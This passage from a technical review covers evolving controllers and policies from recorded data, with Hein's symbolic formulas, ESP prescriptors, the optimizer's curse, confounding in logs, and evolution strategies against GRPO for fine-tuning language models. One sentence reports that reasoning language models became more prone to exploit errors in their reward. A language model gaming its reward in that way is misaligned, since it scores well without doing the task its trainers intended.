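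The networks did better than the formulas in the learned model, which only approximates the original simulations. When Hein and colleagues ran the controllers in those simulations, formulas of complexity 11 or more typically beat the networks on both the cart-pole and the industrial benchmark. They concluded that the networks had exploited errors in the model, which a short formula is less able to do.

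They also tested a shortcut, training a network first and then evolving a formula to copy its outputs. The copies worked about as well as the other formulas on mountain car, but they were worse and less consistent on the cart-pole and did far worse on the industrial benchmark. A formula can match a network closely on average and still differ at the few moments that decide whether the pole falls. Running the formula forward in the model exposes such mistakes, which comparing outputs one at a time may miss.

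### A balancing formula on real hardware

In a later comparison of control methods, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, give an evolved formula for the simulated cart-pole:

$$a = 6.98\,\theta + 2\,\dot\theta + \rho + 0.94\,\dot\rho$$

The action a is the push on the cart, θ is the tilt of the pole, ρ is the position of the cart, and a dot marks a rate of change. The formula has a complexity of 13 and had a penalty of 2.73 in the original simulation. Penalties in this paper are much lower overall than in the 2017 paper, so the two sets are not comparable. A linear quadratic regulator, the textbook method for computing a controller of this form, had a penalty of 3.01. A hand-tuned proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the usual type in industry, had a penalty of 3.04. It responds to the current error, the accumulated error and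 the error's rate of change.

The regulator's output was also a weighted sum of the same four quantities, with nearly the same ratio between the weights on tilt and its rate of change (3.8 against 3.5). So evolution had arrived at a kind of controller that engineers already used. The evolved controller's small advantage may come partly from the scoring, since evolution optimized the benchmark's reward while the regulator optimizes a different objective.

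Hein and colleagues then built a physical cart-pole from cheap parts. A person drove the cart with a game pad, which produced about 17,000 transitions. The sensors were noisy and didn't measure speed, so a formula could use the last ten time steps of the readings, the estimated speeds and the actions, 50 inputs in all. The method produced this formula, in which each subscript gives a value's age in time steps:

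$$a = 25\,\theta_0 + \rho_7 + \dot\rho_1 - \frac{\theta_9}{0.65+\dot\theta_8}$$

Hein and colleagues report that the first formula they generated balanced the pole on the machine itself, although the search had used only a log of a person playing with that machine. They provide a video but no score, number of trials or balancing time, so it is hard to tell how reliable the controller was.

### A simulated chemical reactor

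*Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (Hein and Labisch, 2021) applied the method to a stirred tank in which a raw material, the monomer, turns into polymer. The tank needs heating at first, then cooling because the reaction gives off heat. A PID controller does both to keep the tank near a target temperature, which normally stays constant throughout a batch. For safety, Hein and Labisch left this controller in place and evolved a formula that changes the target from moment to moment.

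Ordinary logs would have been no use for this, because they contain no examples of what happens when the target changes. Hein and Labisch therefore ran 100 new batches, changed the target once in each at a random time, and recorded the response. They trained a neural network on these records and evolved 500 formulas for 100 generations. Each formula's score was the negative of the squared difference between the predicted and the desired temperature, over 100 seconds from each of 100 starting states. Formulas with a complexity above 10 were not noticeably better, and after talking to process experts they picked one with a complexity of 9. Converted to kelvins, it reads:

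$$\hat T = T_{30} - 2\,(T - S) - 6.47$$

S is the temperature the operator wants, T is the current temperature, T₃₀ is the temperature 30 seconds ago, and T̂ is the target that goes to the PID controller. Suppose the operator wants 358 K and the reactor has been at 358 K for the last 30 seconds. The formula gives 351.5 K, which the program raises to 352 K, the lowest target it allows. The controller therefore tends to cool the reactor even when the temperature is exactly right, presumably because the reaction is still producing heat.

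| Desired temperature (K) | Reduction in control deviation (%) |
|---|---|
| 352 | 0.3 |
| 358 | 33.5 |
| 362 | 37.7 |
| 365 | 30.1 |

The formula brought almost no gain at 352 K because it could not set a target below that temperature. At the other temperatures, the PID controller alone overshot, and the formula prevented most of the overshoot. But the 100 batches and the tests all ran in a simulated reactor, a template that Siemens supplies with its process-control software. A real plant would also need safety logic and a switch between manual and automatic control, which Hein and Labisch left out.

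### Readable formulas as a reason to use evolution

An engineer can check a short formula before it controls anything. In the formula for the physical cart-pole, the denominator of the last term is zero if the pole's angular velocity eight steps earlier was −0.65. Near that value, the formula would produce an enormous push. Hein and colleagues don't discuss whether the pole ever reaches that velocity, but anyone who reads the formula can spot this possible problem. It would be very hard to find in the weights of a neural network.

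Short formulas also suit existing plants. Hein and Labisch entered theirs as a few lines of code in the control system's own language. Industry is used to controllers with only a few adjustable numbers. They cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, which found that 97% had a PID structure.

Engineers who want a formula can get one without evolution, as the linear quadratic regulator shows. Evolution becomes useful when nobody knows what form the formula should take. Most machine learning adjusts numbers in small steps that reduce an error, but a plus sign can't be changed into a division sign in small steps. An evolutionary algorithm can swap one for the other and score the result. De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024) make this argument in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, though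 they note that gradient-based methods have also found good control formulas.

Hein's formulas take past readings as separate inputs, and the search gets harder as these inputs multiply. De Vries and colleagues' own contribution is to give formulas a memory instead. They evolve a few extra variables, each with its own differential equation, that accumulate information from past observations. These formulas performed about as well as neural networks with a similar memory. But the researchers scored every candidate in a simulated environment with known equations, so the work doesn't show that such formulas can be evolved from recorded data.

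Reading a formula can reveal a suspicious term, but not an error in the learned model used to score the formula.

### Evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription

Many organizations have records of decisions rather than of machines. A company may know which prices it charged and what it sold, or a hospital which drugs it gave and how the patients fared. Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, present a method for such data, known as ESP. It uses two models:

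$$P_d(C, A) = O \qquad\qquad P_s(C) = A$$

The predictor, P_d, takes a context C and an action A and estimates the outcome O. It can be any model that learns from examples, such as a neural network. The prescriptor, P_s, is a neural network that takes only the context and outputs an action. Nobody knows the best action for each context, so the prescriptor can't be trained on correct answers. Instead, an evolutionary algorithm varies the prescriptor's weights and selects the networks whose actions lead to the best predicted outcomes.

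The full method is a loop:

1. Train the predictor on historical data.
2. Evolve prescriptors, using the predictor to score them.
3. Apply the best prescriptor in the real world.
4. Add the results to the data.
5. Repeat.

Only ESP's first pass relies purely on recorded data. Francon and colleagues had no historical records for their benchmark tests, so they began with random actions and collected new data throughout. On a simple problem with one input and one action, ESP came very close to the best possible solution within 125 trials, while evolution without a predictor was still far from it after 1,000. In the video game Flappy Bird, ESP solved the task in about 80,000 games. Direct evolution failed even with roughly ten times as many, probably because the predictor smooths out abrupt changes in the score, which makes the search easier. These results support learning a model while gathering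 data, which is easier than working from a fixed log.

The best-documented application is to COVID-19. In *From Prediction to Prescription*, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) trained a predictor on public data about infections and eight kinds of restriction, from school closures to travel controls. The prescriptor, a network with 968 adjustable numbers, took in 21 days of infection data and set the strictness of each restriction. Evolving 250 prescriptors for 110 generations took about 72 hours on one computer.

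Each prescriptor received two scores, the predicted number of cases and the total strictness of its restrictions, both averaged over 180 days and 20 countries. The algorithm kept the candidates that no other beat on both scores, as in DyRET, where the scores were speed and stability. Candidates midway between the fewest cases and the lightest restrictions tended to keep restrictions on schools and workplaces and lift the rest. One alternated between weeks of open workplaces and weeks of partly closed ones, which Miikkulainen and colleagues found surprising and worth considering.

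No government had tried this advice when the paper appeared. Miikkulainen and colleagues write that the loop had no third step because the system was not yet part of decision-making, and call it a proof of concept. The predictor was also a weak basis for policy. It did better than four simpler models in a 14-day test, but its forecasts of new cases were off by an average of 42% per country, and the prescriptors' scores depended on 180-day forecasts.

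A follow-up, *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024), started evolution from 169 networks distilled from models that people had built, instead of from random networks. It reports better results than either the human-made models or evolution alone. It also argues that decision-makers would probably prefer the resulting policies, based on how strict governments had actually been, but governments did not test the policies.

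Researchers have since applied ESP to medicine and water supply. *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* (2024) credits the method's strength partly to the changing predictor, since a prescriptor has to do well against several predictors in turn and can't rely on the quirks of one. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (2025) describes a competition entry for controlling chlorine in drinking-water networks. In its successor, *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026), the learned model predicts the state of the water network, and a program calculates the reward from that state. The researchers generate an initial data set once, then keep retraining the model on a mixture of old data and new data from the best controllers, so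 the most recent version also no longer relies on a fixed log.

Both ESP papers of 2020 cite an earlier project on growing basil as a real-world success. Researchers in that project used a model trained on past harvests to search for better growing recipes. The journal *PLOS ONE* retracted the study in October 2021. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2021), the article did not report its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and the data set was too limited for the study's aims. The ESP papers' other practical example is a commercial tool that evolves web page designs.

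Among these studies, the small cart-pole is the clearest case of a controller evolved from recorded data and then run on a physical machine. None of the studies reports such a controller running a working plant.

### Inferring another agent's rule

An observer who wants to infer a rule must measure how closely a candidate resembles the original. The most obvious measure, the difference between their movements, can favour the wrong rule. Suppose a robot in a group runs a wheel at speed 1 when it sees another robot and at −1 when it doesn't, and each happens half the time. A copy with the same rule will see other robots at different moments, so half the time its speed will be off by 2, and its average squared error will be 2. A copy whose wheel never turns is always off by 1, so its average squared error is only 1 and it is rated the better match.

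Li, Gauci and Gross (2016), in *Turing Learning*, avoid the problem by evolving the measure along with the rules. One population consists of candidate rules and the other of classifiers, small neural networks that receive a record of a robot's motion and label it genuine or counterfeit. Classifiers score points for correct labels, and candidate rules score points when classifiers label their motion genuine. As the classifiers improve, crude imitations stop scoring well, so selection favours rules that move more like the original. The name refers to Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. Generative adversarial networks use a similar contest but train both sides with gradients.

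Li and colleagues tested Turing Learning on swarms of simulated robots that gathered together or pushed objects into clusters. Each robot had a simple sensor that detected what was straight ahead, and its rule set the speed of each wheel for each sensor reading. Turing Learning recovered these speeds accurately, which Li and colleagues proved a method based on squared differences could not do. Turing Learning also worked on a swarm of physical robots. The evolved classifiers could also detect robots that were behaving abnormally.

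A log alone is not enough for this method, because robots running the candidate rules have to move among the others to produce the counterfeit records. The observers in these tests knew the form of the rule and only had to find its parameter values. With an animal, they would have to guess the form as well. A perfect result would reproduce the observed behaviour, including its faults, so anyone who wants a better controller would still have to search for one.

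### A robot that models its own body

In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot that searched for a model of its own body before it evolved a gait. Each candidate model was a simulated body with a particular arrangement of legs and joints. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then gave each simulated body the same motor commands and scored it by how closely its tilt matched the record.

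Several different bodies may explain the same few movements. If two candidates differ only in where one leg is attached, a movement that would tilt one by 5 degrees and the other by 20 can show which is right, while a movement that would tilt both by 10 degrees cannot. The program therefore searched for the movement that produced the most different results across the current candidates in simulation, and the robot carried it out. After 16 such movements, the program used the best simulated body to evolve a gait. Choosing movements this way led to the correct body plan more often than choosing them at random.

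After the researchers shortened one of the robot's legs, the program first revised its simulation of the robot's body to fit the new readings. Cully's six-legged robot, by contrast, recovered from damage without identifying what had changed. More recent work on self-modelling uses neural networks trained with gradients. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson trained such a network on short videos of a robot's movements.

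Bongard's robot was efficient because it could choose its next action. An engineer with a fixed log can also fit several models and find the actions on which they disagree, but if the log has no examples of those actions, the engineer can't tell from it which model is right.

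## What goes wrong when recorded data is the only judge?

Until a controller evolved from recorded data runs on the machine, its score is only a prediction. Engineers usually test the learned model first on records they held back, as Hein and colleagues did. This test measures the model's accuracy in situations like those in the log. But evolution keeps the candidates with the highest predicted scores, and those predictions may be too high. These candidates may also act in ways no operator has tried, or score well because of something nobody recorded.

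### Selecting the model's errors

Suppose every candidate controller is truly worth 0, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average prediction is then 0, which is correct, but the search keeps the highest one.

| Candidates scored | Best predicted score, on average | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
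| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

More search raises the predicted score but does not change the performance. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that the winner's average overestimate among N candidates is at most 2σ√(ln N) if the errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They also prove that the overestimate grows at this rate in some cases. This growth is slow, but evolutionary searches are large. Hein's cart-pole run scored about a million formulas, though many were closely related and had similar errors.

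Real candidates differ in quality, so search usually finds one that is better than average. If the true values and the prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 candidates has a predicted score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. An engineer who knew the size of the errors could correct the predictions by halving them, but the search would still select the same candidate.

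Ma and Zhao measured the effect on three design problems for which they knew the true value of every candidate. The largest had 15,625 neural network designs, and the other two involved settings for machine-learning programs. None involved a controller, but the selection step is the same. In one test, they trained a simple linear model on only the worse half of the candidates, which is much like training on a log of mediocre operation. The candidate that the search selected had a predicted score of 0.43 and a true score of 0.34, a gap of 22% of the full range.

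High average accuracy does little to prevent a bad pick. A model can explain nearly all the variation in the true scores and still pick the worst candidate if it overrates that one enough. Ma and Zhao also trained two linear models by the same recipe, and each overrated about a quarter of randomly chosen candidates. When picking the best of 1,000, one model overrated its pick every time and the other never did. Slightly overrating a poor candidate does no harm if another still scores higher, so the risk depends on which candidates a model overrates. Some models became safer as the number of candidates grew, so the steady rise in the table depends on assuming that errors are independent.

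The remedy is to score the winner again using information that played no part in choosing it. In the example where every candidate is worth 0, a second model with independent errors would give the winner a score of 0 on average. Engineers can approximate this by splitting the log and fitting a model to each half, but both models will lack whatever the full log lacks, a problem that a real test avoids. Ma and Zhao recommend repeatedly taking the candidate that the model scores highest in a random pool and testing it against a fresh candidate. On the neural network designs, the results of 120 such rounds had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the loss from trusting the model, while R², the usual measure of accuracy, had a correlation of 0.33.

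### Actions missing from the records

Plant operators mostly keep to settings they trust, so their logs contain many records of a few actions. NeoRL, a benchmark for learning controllers from recorded data, imitates this by using cautious controllers to collect its data. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes that data as narrow and limited. A model trained on data like this has to extrapolate to score a candidate controller that acts differently. *ROOT* (2025), a paper on finding better designs from past data, notes that such predictions are often erratic.

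A larger log of the same kind may not help. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the maximum coverage problem, such as choosing ten sites for radio masts to reach as many households as possible. A greedy algorithm, which adds the best remaining site at each step, reaches at least 63% of the best possible total if it can look up the true coverage of any choice. A model can also learn from random examples to predict the coverage of almost every choice well. Yet earlier researchers proved that no algorithm working only from a feasible number of examples can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best total. The examples may contain too little information about the few sites that matter most.

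Qian and colleagues show that the model needs to be accurate only on the candidates that the search visits. By their formula, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 65% of the best total for ten sites if the model is exact on those candidates. The guarantee falls to 59% if the model may be off by 1%, and to 30% if it may be off by 10%. This explains when a fixed log is enough, but an engineer can't use the log to confirm that the condition holds, because that would require the true values of the candidates visited.

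A common remedy is to penalize uncertainty. Engineers fit several models to the same log, called an ensemble, starting each from different random weights. The predictions tend to agree where the log has plenty of data and to spread out where it has little. Each predicted reward then becomes

$$\tilde r_{\text{penalized}} = \tilde r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda U$$

where U is the spread of the predictions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two models predict 9.5 and 8.5 for a familiar setting, and 14 and 6 for an untried one. The averages are 9 and 10, so the search prefers the untried setting. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 4, so with λ = 1 the scores become 8.5 and 6, and the familiar setting wins. Any λ above about 0.29 reverses the choice, and the log doesn't determine which λ is right.

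Another option is to train the model to make conservative predictions. Ma and Zhao trained models to predict a value that a candidate should exceed 80% of the time. Of two such models trained by the same recipe on one task, one still overestimated the candidate it selected from 100 by more than the allowed margin 30% of the time. The other didn't have this problem, so the particular model in use still needs to be tested.

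Caution can also rule out improvements. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-armed slot machine. The log covers only one arm, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's predictions for the other arm had about ten times the spread, so with a strong enough penalty the controller always pulls the recorded arm. It wins about 50 times in 100 pulls, even if the other arm would have paid 90 times. If ten tries are enough to identify the better arm, a controller that tries the unrecorded arm ten times and then keeps to the better one wins about 90 times if the unrecorded arm pays 90% of the time, and about 46 times if it pays 10%. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, but those ten tries are new trials on the real machine.

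Ni and colleagues built a method on this idea. They give a controller a memory and train it on 100 learned models, without a penalty, so that it can adapt in use. They stop a simulated run when the models' predictions differ by more than they ever do on the recorded data. The table shows how changes to the method affected its average score on simulated walking and running robots, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert controller.

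| Version | D4RL benchmark, 12 data sets | NeoRL benchmark, 9 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models, no penalty | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 20 models, no penalty | 71.6 | 60.3 |
| 5 models, no penalty | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| 100 models, λ = 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 100 models, λ = 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

The effect of the penalty varied widely between data sets. On one set of records from a simulated one-legged hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of the eight low-quality data sets. The best conservative method in the comparison still averaged higher, with 83.6 on D4RL and 73.3 on NeoRL. Caution seems to help when the recorded operation is fairly good but narrow, as it probably is in many industrial plants.

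These scores overstate how well all of the methods would work for an operator who has only a log. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each data set by running finished controllers in the true environment, which such an operator can't do. They note that choosing settings this way is common practice.

Research on designs rather than controllers faces the same difficulty. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the remedies into models built to stay accurate outside the data and generative models that propose promising designs directly. Qian and colleagues' method trains a generative model on sequences of improving designs. Across five tasks from the Design-Bench benchmark, it had the best average rank among 25 methods, at 3.1. But as *ROOT* notes, the amount of recorded data limits all of these approaches.

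### Hidden causes in the records

A model can be misleading even when the log contains many examples of every action. Suppose a plant is equally likely to receive good or bad ore. Operators can tell the quality by eye, but nobody records it. They choose setting A for 80% of the good ore and 20% of the bad, and setting B for the rest.

| Ore | Share processed with A | Yield with A | Yield with B |
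|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 80 | 90 |
| Bad | 20% | 40 | 50 |
| Average in the records | 50% | 72 | 58 |

B yields 10 more than A with either kind of ore, yet A's average in the records is 14 higher. This is because 80% of the A records come from good ore, which gives an average of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72, while only 20% of the B records do, which gives 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58. Statisticians call this confounding. Ore quality affects both the operators' choice of setting and the yield, so in a model that doesn't include ore quality, the effect of the ore appears to be an effect of the setting.

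An evolutionary search using such a model would select a controller that always chooses A, with a predicted yield of 72. In use, it would process equal amounts of good and bad ore and yield 60, which is less than the operators' average of 65 and the 70 that always choosing B would yield. More records of the same kind would only make the misleading averages more precise. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't help either, because the log contains both settings equally often and every model in an ensemble would fit the same averages.

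Measuring the quality of the ore solves the problem if the log includes both settings for each quality and the measurement is accurate. If the operators had always used A for good ore, the log would contain no yields for B with good ore. With an assay that is right 90% of the time, A would still look better by about 1.2 in both the "good" and the "bad" group, because the operators see the true quality and choose accordingly within each group. An assay that is right 95% of the time would put B ahead, but by only 3.6 instead of 10. Recording the operators' own judgement of the ore would also work, because quality affects their choice through that judgement.

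Some important quantities are hard to measure directly. The simulated reactor that Hein and Labisch used includes a "soft sensor", a program that estimates quantities such as the heat of reaction by running a model of the process alongside it. These estimates can reduce confounding, but as with the assay, some confounding remains because the estimates contain errors.

A randomized trial can compare the two settings without measuring the hidden cause, ore quality. If the setting is chosen by coin flip, A and B each receive equal shares of good and bad ore on average, and their expected yields are 60 and 70. With 100 batches per setting, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8, small enough to detect a gap of 10. The trial would not reduce output, because its average yield of 65 matches the operators'. But it would show only which setting is better overall. If A suited good ore and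 B suited bad, the controller would still need a measurement of ore quality to choose between them.

Hein and Labisch's experiment had one feature of such a trial. They changed the target temperature at random times, so no hidden condition could have determined the timing. Hein and colleagues generated the mountain-car and cart-pole logs with random actions, which also rules out this kind of confounding. Their good results on those benchmarks therefore don't show that the method would work on logs from operators who act on what they see.

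### What a fixed log limits

A controller evolved from a fixed log can still outperform every operator recorded in it. Suppose one operator scores 10 for starting a machine and 4 for running it, while another scores 5 and 9. Each totals 14, but a controller that starts the machine like the first operator and runs it like the second could score 19. This works if the log shows the second operator running the machine from the condition the first operator's start leaves it in. Evolution can find such combinations without a new trial.

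Outside knowledge can extend what an engineer can predict from the log. The corridor robot drove with a gain of 1, so it steered by 2 when it was 2 centimetres off the middle. With a gain of 3 it would steer by 6 at that point, but the log only contains a steering command of 6 from when the robot was 6 centimetres off. If the engineer knows from mechanics that the robot responds to a steering command in the same way anywhere in the corridor, the existing records are enough to predict the result.

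Without such knowledge, more search cannot overcome the limit. Two different machines could have produced exactly the same log, even though an untried action would improve the first and damage the second. A controller evolved from that log must either take the action and damage the second machine, or avoid it and forgo the improvement to the first.

Adding the model's own predictions to the log doesn't solve this problem. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a procedure that treats predictions as measurements is certain to approve the worse of two candidates without running any real tests. They recommend using predictions freely to decide what to try next, but basing every conclusion on real tests.

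### Staged trials and their cost

Staged trials follow the same loop as ESP, but engineers first run each new controller within narrow limits around existing practice, with the old controller ready to take over. If the predictions prove accurate, they widen the limits for the next stage. The new records then include actions that the search favours and that the original log may have lacked.

In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of feedback on aircraft wings, using a detailed airflow simulation in place of the real test. The simulation took about 30 processor-core hours on average, compared with a second for a learned model, and often failed to produce a score. Each run of an evolution strategy could use 4,096 predictions from the learned model and 32 simulations. One version finished searching on the learned model and then simulated its 32 best designs. Another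 ran one simulation after every eight generations and used the results to guide the search.

| Required lift | Runs ending with a valid wing, tests after the search | Runs ending with a valid wing, tests during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Medium | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| High | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A third version used the results only to decide which of its finished designs to simulate next, and it succeeded no more often than the version that tested afterwards. Feedback helped when it changed the new designs the search generated. A wing counted as valid if the simulation could score it, so a wing that failed might still be able to fly. The 32 simulations took roughly 970 core-hours per run, while the 4,096 predictions took little more than an hour.

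The choice of tests affects how many are needed. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) describes a method that updates the model with occasional true tests during a search. In its synthetic experiments, the model could become more accurate overall without leading to better choices. Picking tests by expected improvement, a measure of how far a candidate is likely to beat the best so far, required substantially fewer tests than full feedback.

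Guaranteeing that a model's pick is good takes many more true tests than improving the pick. On one difficult synthetic problem, Ma and Zhao needed 7,342 true tests, 600 to train the model and the rest to check it, to guarantee that its pick from 100 candidates would be close to the best at least 90% of the time. When they trained only on the candidates with the highest predictions, they needed 1,800 training tests instead of 600. A weaker guarantee, that a pick would usually reach a given standard, took 120 checks and 200 training tests. This was fewer than testing random candidates would have taken once they needed about four designs, so an engineer who wants one controller for one machine may not save any tests. The guarantee also stops holding whenever someone refits the model, which happens repeatedly in staged trials.

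Starting from a conservative controller may not make the later stages safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on recorded data made reasoning language models more prone to exploit errors in their reward during later online training. This is a reason for caution, but only indirect evidence about machine controllers, because the result comes from language models.

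A failed test in Yang's experiment wasted only computing time. A failure on a gas turbine is far more serious, so the early stages of testing have to stay close to existing practice. Those stages are the safest, but they provide the least information about the unusual controllers whose predictions most need checking.

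## When does evolution beat gradient-based learning?

Trials on a real machine are slow or risky, and trials in a simulator use computing time, so the amount of information a search gets from each trial matters. An evolutionary algorithm gets a single number, the candidate's score. Gradient-based learning uses a slope for each adjustable number in the controller. The slope shows which way to change that number and how strongly the score will respond.

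### What a gradient adds to a score

In the corridor example, a gain of k scores −(k − 3)². A gain of 1 scores −4, but we can't tell from that score alone whether to raise or lower the gain. The slope there is −2 × (1 − 3) = 4, so a small increase in the gain raises the score by about four times as much. With one gain, knowing the slope saves little, because a second trial at 1.5 would also show the right direction. But a neural network may have a million weights, and testing them one at a time would take a million trials. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's calculations, finds all million slopes with about as much computation as running the network two more times.

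Backpropagation needs a known formula from the weights to the score, but a robot's score also depends on the floor, whose effect the controller's formula doesn't include. Reinforcement learning gets around this by having the controller choose its actions partly at random. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

An evolution strategy randomizes the weights instead of the actions, and estimates the gradient from scores alone:

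$$g=\frac{1}{n s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(\theta+s\,e_i)\,e_i$$

Here θ is the list of weights and F is the score. Each eᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number s sets the size of the perturbations, and n is the number of perturbed candidates the program scores. The program adds a small multiple of g to θ and repeats the process.

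For the corridor robot with θ = 1, s = 0.5 and two perturbations, e = 1 and e = −1, the candidates are 1.5 and 0.5, which score −2.25 and −6.25. The estimate is (−2.25 × 1 + −6.25 × −1) / (2 × 0.5) = 4, which is the exact slope.

Each perturbation measures the slope in only one random direction, and when there are many weights, nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient. Suppose the score is quadratic, curves equally in k directions and doesn't change in any others. If the program tries n random directions, both forwards and backwards, and uses the best step size, one step improves the score on average by n/(n + k + 1) times as much as the best step along the exact gradient would.

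| Directions that affect the score (k) | Share of the exact gradient's improvement with n = 30 | n needed for half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 1,001 |
| 1 billion | 0.000003% | About 1 billion |

If every weight affects the score in its own way, the number of evaluations needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. But extra weights don't make the problem harder if they add no new ways to change the score. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of feeding a model every input twice, which doubles the number of weights but leaves the problem equally hard.

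### OpenAI's experiments of 2017

Salimans and his co-workers at OpenAI showed that an evolution strategy could make up for needing more data by running on many processors at once. Their hardest robot task, making a simulated humanoid walk, took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, about as long as reinforcement learning, and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. The machines shared the seeds of their random number generators, so each could reconstruct every perturbation and they only had to exchange scores, instead of the whole gradients that reinforcement learning would have required.

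How much data the evolution strategy needed to match a well-tuned reinforcement learning method depended on the task. It needed 0.3 times as much simulated experience on a swimming robot, but about 7 times as much on a one-legged hopper and 8 times as much on a two-legged walker. Salimans and colleagues also trained networks to play 51 Atari games, for about an hour each on 720 processors. Compared with published results from a day of reinforcement learning, the evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It used about three times as many frames of play but a similar amount of computation, because it didn't use backpropagation.

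### Fine-tuning language models

Until 2025, researchers mostly used evolution strategies on networks with no more than a few million weights. Large language models have billions, and the usual way to improve their reasoning is reinforcement learning. The standard method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

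In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train all the weights of seven language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 perturbed copies per step. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points. GRPO, a gradient-based method, raised it by 21 with the same number of training evaluations, although the researchers tuned GRPO's settings separately for each model.

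An independent test found a much smaller advantage for evolution, or none. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu's code against another implementation of GRPO on two models and four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Two of those comparisons repeated Qiu's own, with the same models and task:

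| Countdown accuracy (%) | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The evolution strategy did about as well as before on one model and better on the other, so that part of the original result holds up. GRPO did far better than before on both models, which suggests that much of evolution's original lead came from a weak GRPO baseline.

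Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolved model lost earlier skills. Its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10% while it trained on Countdown, and kept falling after its Countdown score had levelled off. The GRPO model's accuracy stayed stable. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that this is a general effect. They attribute it to overfitting, because Abdi's group trained on only 200 examples. In their own runs, models mostly kept their skills outside the training task.

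Ba's group gave both methods the same amount of computation and trained three models on school mathematics problems. They measured how often a model answered correctly in one try and how often at least one of 32 tries was correct. The table gives averages over six tasks, in percent.

| Model | 1 try: before | 1 try: GRPO | 1 try: evolution | 32 tries: before | 32 tries: GRPO | 32 tries: evolution |
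|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

GRPO did better with one try, and evolution did better with many. On the largest model, however, evolution slightly lowered the one-try score and barely changed the 32-try score. Ba and colleagues report that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) found a similar advantage for evolution with many tries.

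GRPO tends to concentrate on the answers that already work, which makes rarer correct answers harder to reach. A varied population makes them easier to reach. If two models solve a problem 90% and 10% of the time, trying each once solves it 91% of the time, while trying a model with a 50% success rate twice solves it only 75% of the time. Fine-tuning produces a single model, though, and Ba's proof that this model keeps the advantage holds only under certain conditions.

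### EGGROLL and very large populations

Perturbing every weight of a large model separately is slow, because the processor has to handle a different full set of weights for each candidate. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced a cheaper method called EGGROLL. A network stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. EGGROLL builds the perturbation of each matrix by multiplying two thin ones:

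$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,A B^{\top}$$

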